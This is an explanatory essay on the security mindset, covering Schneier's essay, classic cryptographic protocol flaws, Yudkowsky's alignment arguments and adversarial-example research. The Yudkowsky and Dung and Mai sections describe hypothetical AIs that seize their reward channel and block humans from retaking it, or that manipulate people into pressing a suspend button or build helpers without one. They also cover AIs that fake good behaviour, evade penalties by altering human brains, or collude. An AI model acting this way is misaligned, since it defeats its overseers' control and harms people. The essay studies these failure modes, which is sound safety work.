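# The security mindset, from Bruce Schneier to AI alignment research

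## Schneier's 2008 essay and the security practice behind it

The security mindset is the habit of asking how to make a system fail, as an attacker would. The phrase comes from computer security, and its best-known statement is a short essay by Bruce Schneier, an American cryptographer and security writer. He published it in *Wired* on 20 March 2008 as *Inside the Twisted Mind of the Security Professional* and on his blog five days later as *The Security Mindset*. People worried about advanced artificial intelligence adopted the idea fairly early. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of such systems, connected it to AI in *AI Risk and the Security Mindset* (2013). AI researchers have argued since then about how much of the security field's experience applies to their own.

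Schneier's first two examples are products that work as well for a dishonest customer as for an honest one. The first is an ant farm that Uncle Milton Industries sold without ants. The box held a card on which the buyer wrote an address for the company to mail them to. A friend of Schneier's was surprised that anyone could get ants by post, but Schneier was interested that the company would "send a tube of live ants to anyone you tell them to." The second is SmartWater, a liquid with a unique identifier that owners paint on their valuables to prove ownership. Schneier's response was that he could paint it on someone else's valuables and then call the police.

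Schneier uses these cases to contrast engineers, who think about how to make things work, with security people, who think about how to make them fail. He blames weak voting machines, payment cards, medical devices and internet protocols on designers who were too busy making them work to think about how they could fail. He also thinks this habit of looking for failures is unnatural for most people and much harder to teach than cryptography or safecracking. He presents the claim about teaching as a hunch based only on experience.

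### Kohno's course

Schneier's essay was prompted by an undergraduate computer security course that Tadayoshi Kohno was teaching at the University of Washington that winter. Kohno was already using the phrase "security mindset". His opening posts, on the *Example Security Review #4* page of the course blog, explain it with an imaginary product, the Miracle Foo. Most people who see an advertisement for the Miracle Foo want to try it, but a person with the security mindset wonders how someone could subvert it and probably has a method in mind. Kohno taught this way of thinking because it would remain useful longer than some of the technologies and topics in his courses, which would be out of date in ten years.

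Students had to practise every week for ten weeks by posting an article or a thoughtful comment, and some of the articles had to be security reviews of real technologies. In each review, the student had to name at least two assets worth protecting, two potential adversaries and two potential weaknesses, then propose defences and judge the risks. Kohno also insisted that students state any assumption they made about a product, because a student who guesses how the Miracle Foo works is reviewing "something like the Miracle Foo."

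The form contains most of the field's basic vocabulary. An adversary is an agent that deliberately searches for ways to make a system fail. A vulnerability is a weakness that an adversary can exploit. A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Without one, the claim that a system is secure has no definite meaning, because nearly everything is secure against somebody. A threat model also keeps the habit within bounds. The notes to another course's reading list, *The Security Mindset and Threat Modeling*, describe a kind of paranoia that finds the strangest risks in every situation, and include the question of how threat modelling might put it to rational use.

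Schneier took his third example from one of the student reviews. The student had left her purse at home when she went to collect her car from a dealership's service centre. She gave the attendant her surname and drove away, although the car was in her husband's name and he had dropped it off. In her University of Washington post, *Security Review* (2008), she worked out that a thief could learn a customer's surname by listening at the counter in the morning, trying common names, or befriending someone in the shuttle van. She concluded that the dealership did not need to change its policy, because the owner would discover the theft on arriving to collect the car, the police would look for the plates, the cameras might have recorded the thief, and the prison sentences were long.

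Schneier leaves that conclusion out of his essay, but he allows that readers may quibble with the analysis. He writes that insurance and liability are domain expertise, and that the important thing is to notice the weakness and question it. This limits his claim to finding ways a system could fail, which is what the mindset helps with. Deciding which of them deserve money takes facts about likelihood and cost, and a person may be very good at finding weaknesses but poor at making that decision.

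It is hard to tell whether the course worked, because Schneier points to the students' posts but cites no comparison of students before and after. Kohno kept the same aim. In 2010, in the University of Washington's *The Context for Security*, he compared the coursework to learning French by moving to France. The university's *CSE 484 / CSE M 584* (2023) page still listed the security mindset first among its topics.

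### Ciphers that their designers cannot break

Cryptographers had learned to distrust their own designs long before anyone tried to teach the habit in a ten-week course. Schneier wrote that anyone, amateur or expert, can create an algorithm that he himself cannot break, a remark that Wiktionary's *Schneier's law* dates to 1998. The writer Cory Doctorow later named this Schneier's law. Schneier acknowledges in *Schneier's Law* that Charles Babbage had noted in 1864 that almost everyone who dabbles in ciphers becomes convinced that he can build an unbreakable one. Schneier's own point is that people who fail to break their own cipher take this as a sign that it is strong, when it may only mean that they are weak attackers.

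Schneier (1999), in *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis*, describes a client who insisted on designing his own encryption algorithm. Schneier's firm, Counterpane, broke the first version in a day, the second in two days, and then the third. The client repaired the algorithm after each break, and the fourth version survived the 40 hours that the contract paid for. The client left happy, but Schneier thought he was in a way worse off than when he started. Any competent cryptographer would have caught the flaws in the first version, whereas the fourth came with a written report that experts had failed to break it, so probably nobody would examine it closely again. The repairs had removed only flaws that these reviewers could find, and any others remained.

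Schneier says that most good cryptography got to be good through a cycle of breaking and fixing, but the value of that cycle depends on who does the breaking and for how long. The designers of IPSec, a set of protocols for securing internet traffic, worked in public while outsiders attacked successive drafts, and the established cipher DES had been through hundreds of thousands of hours of analysis. No single company can pay for that much scrutiny of its own design. Even then, Schneier writes, a review "can only prove insecurity; it can never prove security." People still ignore the resulting advice to use published, heavily attacked algorithms. Schneier (2015), in *Amateurs Produce Amateur Cryptography*, reported that two researchers, Philipp Jovanovic and Samuel Neves, had broken the home-made encryption in a protocol for smart electricity grids.

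### Satan's computer

Ross Anderson and Roger Needham, two Cambridge computer scientists, argued in 1995 that a strong cipher does not make a secure system. Their paper, *Programming Satan's Computer*, clearly explains why malicious faults differ from random ones. They observe that in most engineering, the computer is more or less good and the program is probably fairly bad. They call this programming Murphy's computer, after the law that whatever can go wrong will. A network under an adversary's control is Satan's computer, which gives answers that are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment."

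Their simplest case is a fraud against one of Britain's largest banks. The bank wanted its cash machines to keep working while the mainframe was busy overnight, so it stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip, where the machine could check it without the mainframe. But nothing tied the PIN to the account number next to it. A criminal with a card-encoding machine wrote another customer's account number onto his own card, typed his own PIN, and took money from the other account without having to break the encryption. Random damage to a strip would almost never produce somebody else's account number, so a designer who tested only for accidental damage would have missed the flaw.

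Subtler errors lasted for years in public view. In 1978 Needham and Michael Schroeder had published a protocol, meaning a fixed exchange of messages, by which two parties could identify each other over a network. Each party has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message that only that party can read. Three messages do the work:

1. Alice sends Bob a fresh random number, *N*<sub>A</sub>, and her name, encrypted with Bob's key.
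2. Bob returns *N*<sub>A</sub> together with a random number of his own, *N*<sub>B</sub>, encrypted with Alice's key.
3. Alice returns *N*<sub>B</sub>, encrypted with Bob's key.

Only Bob could have read *N*<sub>A</sub> and only Alice could have read *N*<sub>B</sub>, so each seems to have proof of the other's identity. Gavin Lowe found the flaw in 1995. Suppose Alice opens a session with Charlie, who is dishonest. Charlie decrypts her first message, re-encrypts it with Bob's key and sends it to Bob, who believes it came from Alice. Bob's reply is encrypted for Alice, so Charlie cannot read it, but he can forward it to her. Alice sees *N*<sub>A</sub> in the reply, assumes Charlie wrote it, and returns *N*<sub>B</sub> encrypted with Charlie's key. Charlie can now read *N*<sub>B</sub>, which only Alice should have been able to send, and he passes it to Bob. The fix is to put names in the messages,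 because if Bob's reply included his name, Alice would notice that it did not come from Charlie.

The flaw had gone unnoticed for seventeen years in a three-line protocol. Whether it was a flaw depends on the threat model. Lawrence Paulson, a Cambridge colleague, recalls that the finding annoyed Needham. *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I* (Paulson, 2022) explains that the 1978 paper assumed an intruder who controls the network and can copy, alter or replay messages. Lowe's attack also needs Alice to start a conversation with a dishonest participant. The protocol fails under a stricter model, published by Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao five years after the protocol, which counts the enemy among the legitimate participants. Anderson and Bond similarly defend another of Needham and Schroeder's protocols, in which a server generates the key, against a different complaint. They argue that its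 inventors had claimed only to protect honest insiders from dishonest outsiders. Even so, Needham and Anderson's joint paper listed Lowe's attack among the serious errors that had taken years to find. They drew the general rule that designers should write into each message whatever its meaning depends on, such as who is speaking and to whom, and should state their own assumptions and goals just as explicitly.

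### Harmless failures

Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, was interested in weaknesses that designers notice but decide to ignore, unlike the one the bank's designers overlooked. Within days of Schneier's essay, he discussed its ant farm example in Princeton CITP's *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, pointing out that even Schneier names no terrible consequence of sending ants to a stranger. Felten calls such a case a harmless failure, meaning that an adversary can cause something anomalous that does no direct damage. Security people dislike these failures anyway, because a clever adversary can often combine several of them into something dangerous. A commenter on the post recalled an example. After a notorious spammer told reporters that people who disliked his messages could just delete them, readers signed him up for printed catalogues at hundreds of websites and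 inundated him with paper.

Felten's main example was in the news that month. Companies that send automatic email, such as notices of flight delays, often do not want replies, and many of them put a made-up address at donotreply.com in the sender field. The domain belonged to Chet Faliszek, who had bought it in 2000 for fun. Some customers replied anyway, and their replies went to him. He also received the automatic notices that mail servers return when they cannot deliver a message, some of which contained the whole original message. Shostack + Friends' *Ain't Nobody's Business But My Own* (2008) reports that the email he received included financial mail from Capital One and Merrill Lynch, a bank's network diagrams with data on its vulnerabilities, and correspondence from the US Department of Homeland Security. Faliszek posted the best of it on his blog and removed items for anyone who could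 show a donation to an animal charity.

Felten reasons that the senders must have known they did not control the domain, so they must have regarded any stray reply as harmless. He sees two ways they could have avoided the trouble. They could have thought carefully about everything that might arrive at the address and realised that some of it was sensitive, or they could have removed the anomaly without knowing what harm it might do. The first way works for people who are clever enough, but Felten prefers the second, which always works, because somebody out there is surely cleverer and more motivated than the designer.

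The company could easily have followed that rule here by using a return address at its own domain. The rule is less obviously right for the car dealership, which would have to ask every customer for identification to close the gap. Felten concedes that many harmless failures never lead to anything, and he doesn't give a way to predict which ones will.

### The engineers' objection

Less than three hours after the essay appeared on Schneier's blog, a reader signing as Fred P objected that good engineering requires thinking about failures, intentional or not. Another reader cited Henry Petroski, an engineer who wrote books on failure in design, and added that police officers and accountants also look for weaknesses. The next day, McGee (2008) argued similarly in *designing with failure in mind* that good designers allow for human weakness, and that only poor or lazy ones gloss over the ways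 a system can fail.

Another reader, Pat Cahalan, gave the best reply. He wrote that engineers do study failure, but mostly failures with no intelligence behind them, such as those caused by a load beyond the design limit, a flood that softens the soil under a building, or lightning on a power line, while security people study failures that somebody has engineered. A test engineer with 17 years in an electronics plant agreed, saying he was professionally paranoid about equipment breaking down by itself but not about people breaking it on purpose.

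A designer can rely on a failure being improbable only as long as nobody is choosing the inputs, as an example from a commenter on the Princeton CITP post shows. Some programs mark the beginning and end of an embedded file with a random string of 32 bytes. If the same string happened to occur inside the file, the program would cut the file off in the wrong place, but the chance of this is so small (the commenter put it at 1 in 2<sup>192</sup>) that a programmer can reasonably ignore it. If the program instead builds its "random" string from the machine's serial number, the time of day and a counter, someone who knows these can predict the string and plant it in a file, and the chance of failure rises to something like 1 in 100.

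So the objection corrects Schneier's sentence about what good engineering involves, but a narrower claim still holds. Cahalan added that natural failures are often orders of magnitude more likely than malicious ones, so in practice the engineer may be the better person to listen to. The profession has not separated the two kinds of failure very sharply. Anderson, in *Curriculum Vitae*, describes security engineering as building systems that stay dependable "in the face of malice, error or mischance."

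A commenter on the Princeton blog, who signed as Richard, rejected even the narrower claim. He argued that in a system running many processes at once, chance has billions of opportunities to cause a failure and is harder to guard against than any human adversary. When he had to guarantee such a system, he modelled its faults as deliberate attacks, though he knew there was no attacker. Anderson and Needham had ended their paper with a similar hope, that programming "Satan's computer", which an adversary controls, would help people program "Murphy's", which fails by chance. If Richard is right, the mindset may be useful wherever enough possibilities get tried, even without an adversary.

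Machine learning is a case of this kind. The builders of a modern AI system do not write out its behaviour line by line. They choose a training objective, a numerical score for the system's performance, and run a procedure that repeatedly adjusts the system's internal settings to raise that score. This is optimization, a systematic search that favours some outcomes over others, whether or not anyone intends harm. Because the search favours high scores, it can produce a system that scores well but does not behave as its builders wanted. AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers intend. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky applied Schneier's idea to this problem with one large change of emphasis. In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), he treats optimization as more important than the adversary.

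## Yudkowsky's version for AI alignment, 2015 to 2018

Yudkowsky applied the security mindset to AI in *AI safety mindset*, an undated article on Arbital, a wiki where he explained much of his theory of AI alignment. The article contrasts building a bridge with securing a computer. An engineer can search through possible bridges until one stands up, but someone securing a computer needs a design that survives every attack its opponents can think of. Success is harder to reach in security, and it is also harder to recognise, because a hundred failed attacks do not show that the next one will fail.

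Yudkowsky offers this as a loose metaphor, since a bridge also has to withstand every wind. But wind isn't aimed at the weakest joint, so he expects most bridges by competent engineers to be pretty good and most new ciphers to fail.

Predicting what an AI will do can also require a claim that holds "for every" option, even if nobody is attacking. Suppose an AI takes whichever action scores highest on some function *U*. If its designers predict that it will take action *x*, they are claiming that *U*(*x*) is at least as high as *U*(*y*) for every other action *y* open to the AI, including actions they have never thought of. The prediction is wrong if even one overlooked *y* has a higher score.

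Yudkowsky's main example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of a general agent that no real computer could run. AIXI receives a number, its reward, through a channel such as a sensor, and chooses the actions that lead to the most reward. Hutter imagined that the programmers would control the channel and train the agent by rewarding good behaviour. His student Nick Hay noticed that the agent could instead take over the channel, set the number high and keep it there, whereas the programmers might give reward rarely or stop giving it. So a sufficiently capable AIXI, correctly following Hutter's formula, would rank seizing the channel and stopping anyone from taking it back above pleasing the programmers.

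Jürgen Schmidhuber, another AI researcher, made a similar prediction at a conference. He thought that an AI with the goal of compressing its sensory data better would do science and make art, since both reveal patterns that shorten the description of the world. Yudkowsky points out that the AI could score much better by building a device that encrypts a long string of zeros. The AI would look at the output, which seems random, and then have the device reveal the key, which would let it compress the data to almost nothing. Yudkowsky suspects that Schmidhuber's mind was reluctant to search for options he would not have liked, as happens to people who cannot break their own ciphers.

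Both examples concern an agent that chooses whichever of its possible actions gets the highest score on a stated measure. Readers commenting under the article disagreed about whether the comparison with security extends to systems that end up pursuing something other than that score.

### Safe with any amount of power

To explain why he does not conclude that AI developers should build stronger walls, Yudkowsky imagines a machine that performs a dangerous action only when it receives a 20-character password. Its builder locks it in a fortress and proves mathematically that the program can answer only "Yep" to the right password and "Nope" to a wrong one. A cryptographer gets the password anyway by timing the answers. The program checks each guess one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch, so it takes slightly longer to reject a guess with the right first letter. Even if the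 password contained only lowercase letters, someone guessing blindly would face about 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> possibilities. Someone timing the answers has to test only 26 letters at each of 20 positions, or 520 candidates, though each must be tried many times to distinguish the timing difference from noise. The builder's proof is correct, but it does not cover how long the program takes to answer.

Yudkowsky writes that defenders can, with tremendous effort, force a major government to send burglars instead of breaking in over the internet. He doubts that people could do as much against an AI as far beyond them as they are beyond mice. He therefore adds that people should not create such an adversary, a rule with no strong counterpart in computer security. In his view, safeguards may be a sensible fallback, but the first line of defence should be an AI that does not try to get past them.

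Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety* turns the rule into a question about a design: would the result be bad if the AI suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome it chose? If so, Yudkowsky counts the design as faulty, however unlikely such power is, because only ignorance or weakness was keeping the AI harmless. He compares this to a bug that would make a rocket's engines explode when four planets line up. Even if no such alignment were due for a century, NASA would fix the bug, concluding that the program mishandles some general case of which the alignment is only one instance.

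The test affects how developers would prepare for a sudden gain in the AI's ability. Watching the AI and pressing a pause button works only if no gain happens faster than they can react. A design that passes the test would have the AI detect the gain and pause until someone approved it. For the same reason, Yudkowsky prefers a list of permitted actions to a list of forbidden ones, which has gaps when new options appear. He would still put the hardware in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, in case the AI tried to contact the outside world without approval.

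One commenter doubted that the standard suits a system of many interacting parts. He asked whether such a system must stay safe even if one part becomes omniscient and the others do not. He thought a large gap between parts was unlikely to open unnoticed, and that designers could say fairly precisely how small the gap must stay. The reply was that the system should detect when one part gets too far ahead, then limit that part or shut down. The disagreement is over whether a designer may rely on an estimate of what is likely. Engineers rely on such estimates whenever they build for a hundred-year flood. Yudkowsky forbids it here because he does not trust anyone's estimate of what a smarter system could do.

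A design that pauses is also harder to specify than it sounds. Yudkowsky (2016), in *AI Alignment*, the slides for a talk that May, worked through a toy robot that scores 1 for a full cauldron and 0 for an empty one. Its designers add a suspend button and change the score so that, once someone has pressed it, the robot gets 1 for suspending itself. But suspending is easier than filling a cauldron, so the robot can expect a higher score with the button pressed, and it tries to get someone to press it. The next attempt adds a correction θ to the score after a press:

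θ = max E[*U*<sub>normal</sub>] − max E[*U*<sub>suspend</sub>]

Here E means the expected score, and each term is the best score the robot could expect from filling the cauldron or from suspending itself. With θ added, a press doesn't change the robot's expected score, so the robot no longer tries to cause one. But it behaves as if nobody will ever press the button. It has no incentive to keep the button attached, and it may build helpers that have no button. Yudkowsky called the suspend button a wide-open problem, so in 2016 nobody knew how to satisfy the omnipotence test.

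### Ordinary paranoia and deep security

Yudkowsky wrote his 2017 account of the security mindset as a conversation between Amber, a philanthropist, and Coral, a security professional. Coral uses an example to explain why optimization matters more than the adversary. Suppose a program takes one kilobyte of input, and 10<sup>100</sup> of the possible inputs make it misbehave. One kilobyte is 8,000 bits, so there are 2<sup>8,000</sup> possible inputs, or about 10<sup>2,400</sup>, and only one in 10<sup>2,300</sup> is bad. A machine that had tried a billion random inputs every second since the Big Bang would have tried fewer than 10<sup>27</sup>, and its chance of having hit a bad one would be below 1 in 10<sup>2,270</sup>.

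An attacker who understands the program may find a bad input quickly, and so may any other search that happens to favour features that bad inputs share. Yudkowsky uses this point to extend the argument from hackers to AI. The example does not show how often an AI's search will favour bad inputs, and a search for something unrelated to them would find them no more often than a random search would.

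Coral divides the security mindset into two skills. The easier one, ordinary paranoia, is imagining particular attacks and blocking each one. An ordinary paranoid worries that someone will read the file of users' passwords, so he encrypts the file and hides the key somewhere else on the disk. Coral asks why he doesn't encrypt that key too, and go on until he has seven keys in seven places. But the keys are not independent. An attacker who has read the file and the first key has probably found a way to read the disk directly, and can use it to get the other six. The code for hiding the fourth key may even contain the bug that let the attacker in.

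The harder skill, deep security, is redesigning the system so that its safety depends on fewer assumptions. In this case, the computer can store only a one-way hash of each password, the output of a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. When someone logs in, the computer hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who reads the file gets nothing that the login page will accept, so the designer no longer has to assume that nobody can read the disk. Coral would still protect the disk as a second line of defence.

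She says a system's security rests on a safety story, the chain of reasoning and assumptions behind the belief that it is safe. She advises writing the story down as neutral facts, though she admits this may not work. In her example, she replaces "Nobody can guess the password", which only restates the hope, with two beliefs: every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, or about 10<sup>15</sup> equally likely possibilities, and no attacker gets more than a trillion tries. The limit on tries rests on three more beliefs: the system rejects attempts less than a second apart, the attacker gives up within a month, and he opens fewer than 300,000 connections at once. A month has about 2.6 million seconds, so he gets at most 780 billion guesses, and his chance of finding a given password is below 1 in 1,000.

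Writing the story out also makes a gap in it easier to see. The one-second wait slows down only people who use the login page. As Yudkowsky notes on Arbital, someone who has stolen the hashes can test guesses on his own computers, so the figure of a trillion assumes the hashes have not been stolen. Yudkowsky wants AI developers to examine their beliefs in this way. Instead of saying "I believe my AGI won't want to kill anyone" (AGI is artificial general intelligence), they would write down which systems their training procedure can produce and why none of them would figure out how to kill the programmers. He concedes that his own attempt at such a statement is not neutral enough.

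Amber objects that hashing is just a cleverer idea than hiding keys, and that the two skills lie on a continuum. Coral answers that real categories are often fuzzy, but guesses that two different kinds of thinking are at work. A reader who had taken a university course in computer security replied that the marks in the class had a single peak, where one might expect two if people either had the talent or lacked it. This is fairly weak evidence, because people without the talent may not enrol and an exam mostly tests what the course taught. Yudkowsky gave little evidence for two kinds of thinking, as even a defender of the dialogues admitted. The difference between the two designs holds up better than the difference between the two kinds of people, because whether the computer can recover a password doesn't depend on how the designer thought of the design.

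### Layers that fail together

The problem with the seven keys also affects defence in depth, a strategy that several AI companies now endorse. It combines imperfect protections in the hope that at least one will work. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, illustrate the problem with ten techniques that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together once in ten billion. If they always fail in the same conditions, the chance stays at one in ten, which is worse than a single technique that fails one time in a hundred.

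Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques with seven conditions that might defeat them. In one condition, an AI learns early in training to fake good behaviour. In another, judging an answer is not much easier than producing it. The techniques that are easy to apply had nearly the same weaknesses. Training on another AI's ratings and training a strong model under a weaker supervisor were vulnerable to the same six conditions. Training on human ratings was vulnerable to five of those six. The only reason it wasn't vulnerable to the sixth, collusion between AIs, is that it involves no second AI.

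A more promising pair was debate, in which two AIs argue before a human judge, and representation engineering, which alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Debate might expose an AI that fakes good behaviour, which representation engineering might miss, while representation engineering avoids most of debate's weaknesses. Neither deals with an AI that generalizes from its training in a dangerous way. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. They reasoned about which conditions apply and did not measure how often the techniques fail together.

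Dung and Mai agree with Coral that similar layers add little. Coral wants one main defence that should simply work, with others behind it. Dung and Mai instead look for layers with different weaknesses, because they think no single technique will be reliable enough. Their approach seems better suited to AI alignment, which has no equivalent of the one-way hash.

### The merchant drones

Yudkowsky's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017) continues the conversation with the question of who could build a secure system of a new kind. Amber has invested in a company that raised $100 million to make drones that fly around poor countries buying and selling goods. Its head, Mr. Topaz, plans to think about security after the prototype works. When Amber worries that someone might trick the drones into handing out money, Topaz answers that of course the company won't program them to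 give money to just anyone. Coral then decides that the project is hopeless, because Topaz imagines only the system working as he intends.

In Coral's view, someone with the full security mindset has to lead such a project, or at least be a cofounder whom the others trust. An outside adviser would have to win an argument over every precaution. Investors who lack the skill would also struggle to recognise it in the people they hire. The company cannot add security at the end, because every part an attacker can reach has to be sound, and so does every part those parts interact with. Coral optimistically estimates that building in security adds 50% to the project's time or two years, whichever is less. A rival who skips this work can always go faster.

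Amber suggests that some advice might raise the chance of success from 0% to 10%. Coral replies that effort multiplies the odds rather than adding percentage points. If the odds against Topaz are 1,000,000 to 1, advice that improves them fivefold brings them to 200,000 to 1, and his chance rises from 0.0001% to 0.0005%. For a project with a 15% chance, the same fivefold gain changes the odds from 15 to 85 to 75 to 85, a chance of about 47%. For a project already at 95%, it would add only four points. The chance of success therefore follows an S-shaped logistic curve, which is nearly flat at both ends.

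The arithmetic is right, but Coral has no evidence for her odds of a million to one. One reader asked whether she could make a million such predictions and be wrong only once. Even a small doubt changes the result. If there is a 1% chance that she has misjudged Topaz and his project really has a 15% chance, his overall chance is about 0.15%. The fivefold gain then adds about 0.3 percentage points, about 800 times as much as on Coral's figures.

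The same reader mentioned PayPal, which succeeded largely because it was good at fighting fraud, although its founders had not expected fraud to be a problem. Another described a medical equipment company that put one of its own developers in charge of security and sent him to courses and hacker conferences for years, until he could tell good consultants from bad ones. These cases suggest an organisation can learn the skill after it has started, if it survives its early mistakes.

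A reader who had worked for a fraud-prevention consultancy questioned whether lax companies are making a mistake. Banks, the reader said, lose some money to fraud every year and reimburse their customers. Losses a hundred times larger would ruin them, but they think this unlikely and spend accordingly. Coral partly agrees, saying that it is reasonable to fix bugs as they appear in a product that handles no money or valuable data and cannot injure anyone. She also asks whether the drone company could repay every customer if it lost a whole day's goods, and Amber says it couldn't. So the disagreement is mostly about whether anyone knows the maximum loss from a failure. Another reader took the many small holes as a reason to suspect that the losses could grow.

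### Rockets, space probes and ciphers

Yudkowsky thinks that a failure of advanced AI could have no such limit, and he compares the difficulty of AI with that of rockets, space probes and cryptography. Rockets are hard, according to his 2016 slides, because "huge stresses break things that don't break in normal engineering." In AI, the stress comes from greater ability. In his fable, programmers build an AI to produce smiles. While it is weak, it does so by improving people's lives. As it gets smarter, it plans to give them heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for administering drugs. It then plans to alter people's brains to make them produce their own opiates. Yudkowsky calls this a "nearest unblocked strategy", the closest option that escapes the penalty. The AI behaves reassuringly in the meantime because it expects the programmers to disapprove. Its goal was the same from the start,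 but became dangerous as the AI found more ways to pursue it.

Yudkowsky uses space probes to illustrate the need to get things right the first time. He writes on Arbital that NASA has no intelligent adversary, but it cannot wait for a probe to fail before fixing the software, so it fixes every fault it finds, however exotic. Whether AI is like this depends on how fast it improves. The slides acknowledge that someone who expects no rapid gains in ability will not expect to suddenly find it too late to change an AI's goals.

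Yudkowsky takes from cryptography the idea of a search that finds states the designer never considered, along with some working habits. These include the outside review that Schneier recommended and keeping a scheme simple enough to analyze mathematically. His example of harmful complexity is the German Enigma machine. In 1926 its designers added a reflector that sent each letter back through the wheels for more scrambling. As a result, no letter could be encrypted as itself, which greatly helped the codebreakers. He distrusts complicated AI safety schemes for the same reason. He does not claim that the comparison between cryptography and AI alignment is exact, since an AI that turns out as its makers intend is not an adversary.

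By 2018 Yudkowsky was also using rockets to defend his institute's abstract mathematics. He imagined a world that has aircraft but no calculus or theory of gravity, where people expect to reach the Moon by pointing a rocket at it. Theorists there ask how fast a cannonball must be fired to circle a perfectly round, airless planet forever. They do not intend to launch anything from a cannon, but people who cannot solve this problem do not understand orbits and have little hope of steering a rocket to the Moon. Some readers replied that engineers could launch rockets anyway and learn from the ones that missed. The cannonball analogy does not address this objection, so Yudkowsky has to rely on his analogy with a space probe, which nobody can repair after launch.

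## Security methods in machine learning, from image classifiers to AI agents, 2018 to 2026

Machine-learning researchers already had a security problem they could test, while Yudkowsky was arguing about machines that nobody had built. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that they could make a neural network mislabel a picture it had classified correctly by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a machine-learning model err. Over the next five years researchers published dozens of defences, and other researchers soon broke most of them.

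### Games without a real attacker

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, complained that most defence papers studied "abstract, toy games" that matched no particular threat. Well over fifty papers used roughly the same rules. The attacker receives a random image *x* of the kind the model normally handles and may add a change δ, provided its size stays below a limit ε. He looks for the change that makes the model most wrong:

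δ<sub>adv</sub> = arg max *L*(*x* + δ, *y*), over all δ with ‖δ‖ < ε

Here *y* is the correct label and *L* measures the model's error. One common measure of size is the largest change to any single pixel. These rules make defences easy to compare, but they poorly predict which changes people notice. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel is hard to see, yet it usually counts as a large change. Gilmer and colleagues also looked for a real product whose attacker would need an undetectable change and found no convincing case.

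"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" (2018) argued that researchers should start by describing the attacker. The attacker may want a particular error or any error, and may know the model's inner workings or only its answers to the inputs he submits. He may be limited to changes nobody could detect, changes that preserve the content, inputs that look unsuspicious, or inputs that carry a payload such as an advertisement, or he may face no limit. It also matters who moves first. An attacker who has to commit to a method gives the defender examples to train on, but a defender who goes first has to withstand methods that nobody has invented yet.

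One of their examples is a man who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match to people who have not paid. The streaming site has a model that compares each stream with the original broadcast and shuts down any that match. Any error that keeps his stream running serves his purpose. The fight has to remain watchable, but his viewers are on his side and will put up with obvious changes. Real pirates crop the picture or film a television screen, so a defence against invisible changes would be almost useless here. The attacker probably knows little about the model beyond whether his streams survive, and the site can retrain it before the next fight.

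Papers often gave the example of an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that the attacker could knock the sign over instead, which takes no expertise and always works. The cars' designers have to deal with missing signs anyway.

They also tested the best defence then available for a standard collection of handwritten digits. Nobody had broken it under the usual rules, but it failed every time when they changed only the background and left the digit legible. Drawing a random line across the image also typically caused an error within about six tries, and required no knowledge of the model.

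Many defences made the model less accurate on ordinary images. Most of the group thought this made it less secure, because an attacker could submit unaltered images until one failed. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed. He thought how easily an attacker could find and repeat an error mattered more than how many errors there were. He preferred to weight accuracy on ordinary and adversarial images by how often attackers would be present. In one comparison, a defended model was better than an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

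### Attacking one's own defence

Goodfellow also worked on the field's best-known advice about testing, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). In it, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues agreed that the usual rules were unrealistic but defended them as a first test, because a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against a realistic attacker. A model that passes may still fail against one. They also wanted to explain why researchers kept believing in defences that did not work.

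They required every defence to come with a threat model, because without one, no experiment could disprove its claims. The threat model also limits critics, who have not broken a defence if they alter an input more than the defence was claimed to withstand. It should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, a rule that cryptographers have followed since Auguste Kerckhoffs stated it in 1883. The designer may keep a small secret, such as an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot work it out from the system's outputs.

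Their most important requirement was an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. Many attacks on image classifiers use the gradient, which measures how the model's error changes with each pixel. Some defences stop these attacks by making the gradient useless, but images that fool the model still exist. An attacker can estimate the gradient by submitting many slightly different images. He can also train a similar model without the defence, find images that fool it, and try them on the original, since the same images often fool both. Testing a new defence only with attacks designed for older ones therefore reveals very little.

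Schneier's client had made much the same mistake when he took a failed attack as evidence that his cipher was strong. Carlini and colleagues came close to Schneier's phrase when they recommended "applying the same mindset that a future adversary would apply." They also suggested ways to tell a strong defence from a weak attack. An attack should succeed more often when it is allowed to make larger changes to the input, and very large changes should reduce the model to guessing. An adaptive attack should do better than any other. Otherwise, something is probably wrong with the attack. They warned that a completely ineffective defence could still pass every item on their checklist, and in the first item they told readers not to follow the list mindlessly.

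These methods are also useful when nobody is attacking. As in Coral's one-kilobyte example, a determined search may find a failure that random tests would almost certainly miss. If a powerful search finds nothing, that is good reason to think chance will not cause a failure either.

### Which safety problems involve an adversary

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, by Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), including John Schulman of OpenAI and Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley, covers attacks as part of a wider research programme. It divides safety into four areas containing twelve problems. An appendix marks the problems that involve adversaries or deception, which it defines as hazards from "a person, system, or force that aims to attack, subvert, or deceive."

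| Area | Aim | Problems marked as involving an adversary | Other problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Withstand attacks and unusual events | Adversarial attacks | Rare, extreme events |
| Monitoring | Detect misuse and unexpected behaviour | Spotting anomalies; making outputs honest and well calibrated; finding hidden functions | None |
| Alignment | Represent human values and pursue them safely | Gaming a measure that stands in for the real goal | Learning values; acting on them; clarifying them; avoiding unintended consequences |
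| Systemic safety | Reduce risks from the way people and institutions handle AI | Cybersecurity | Better decision-making |

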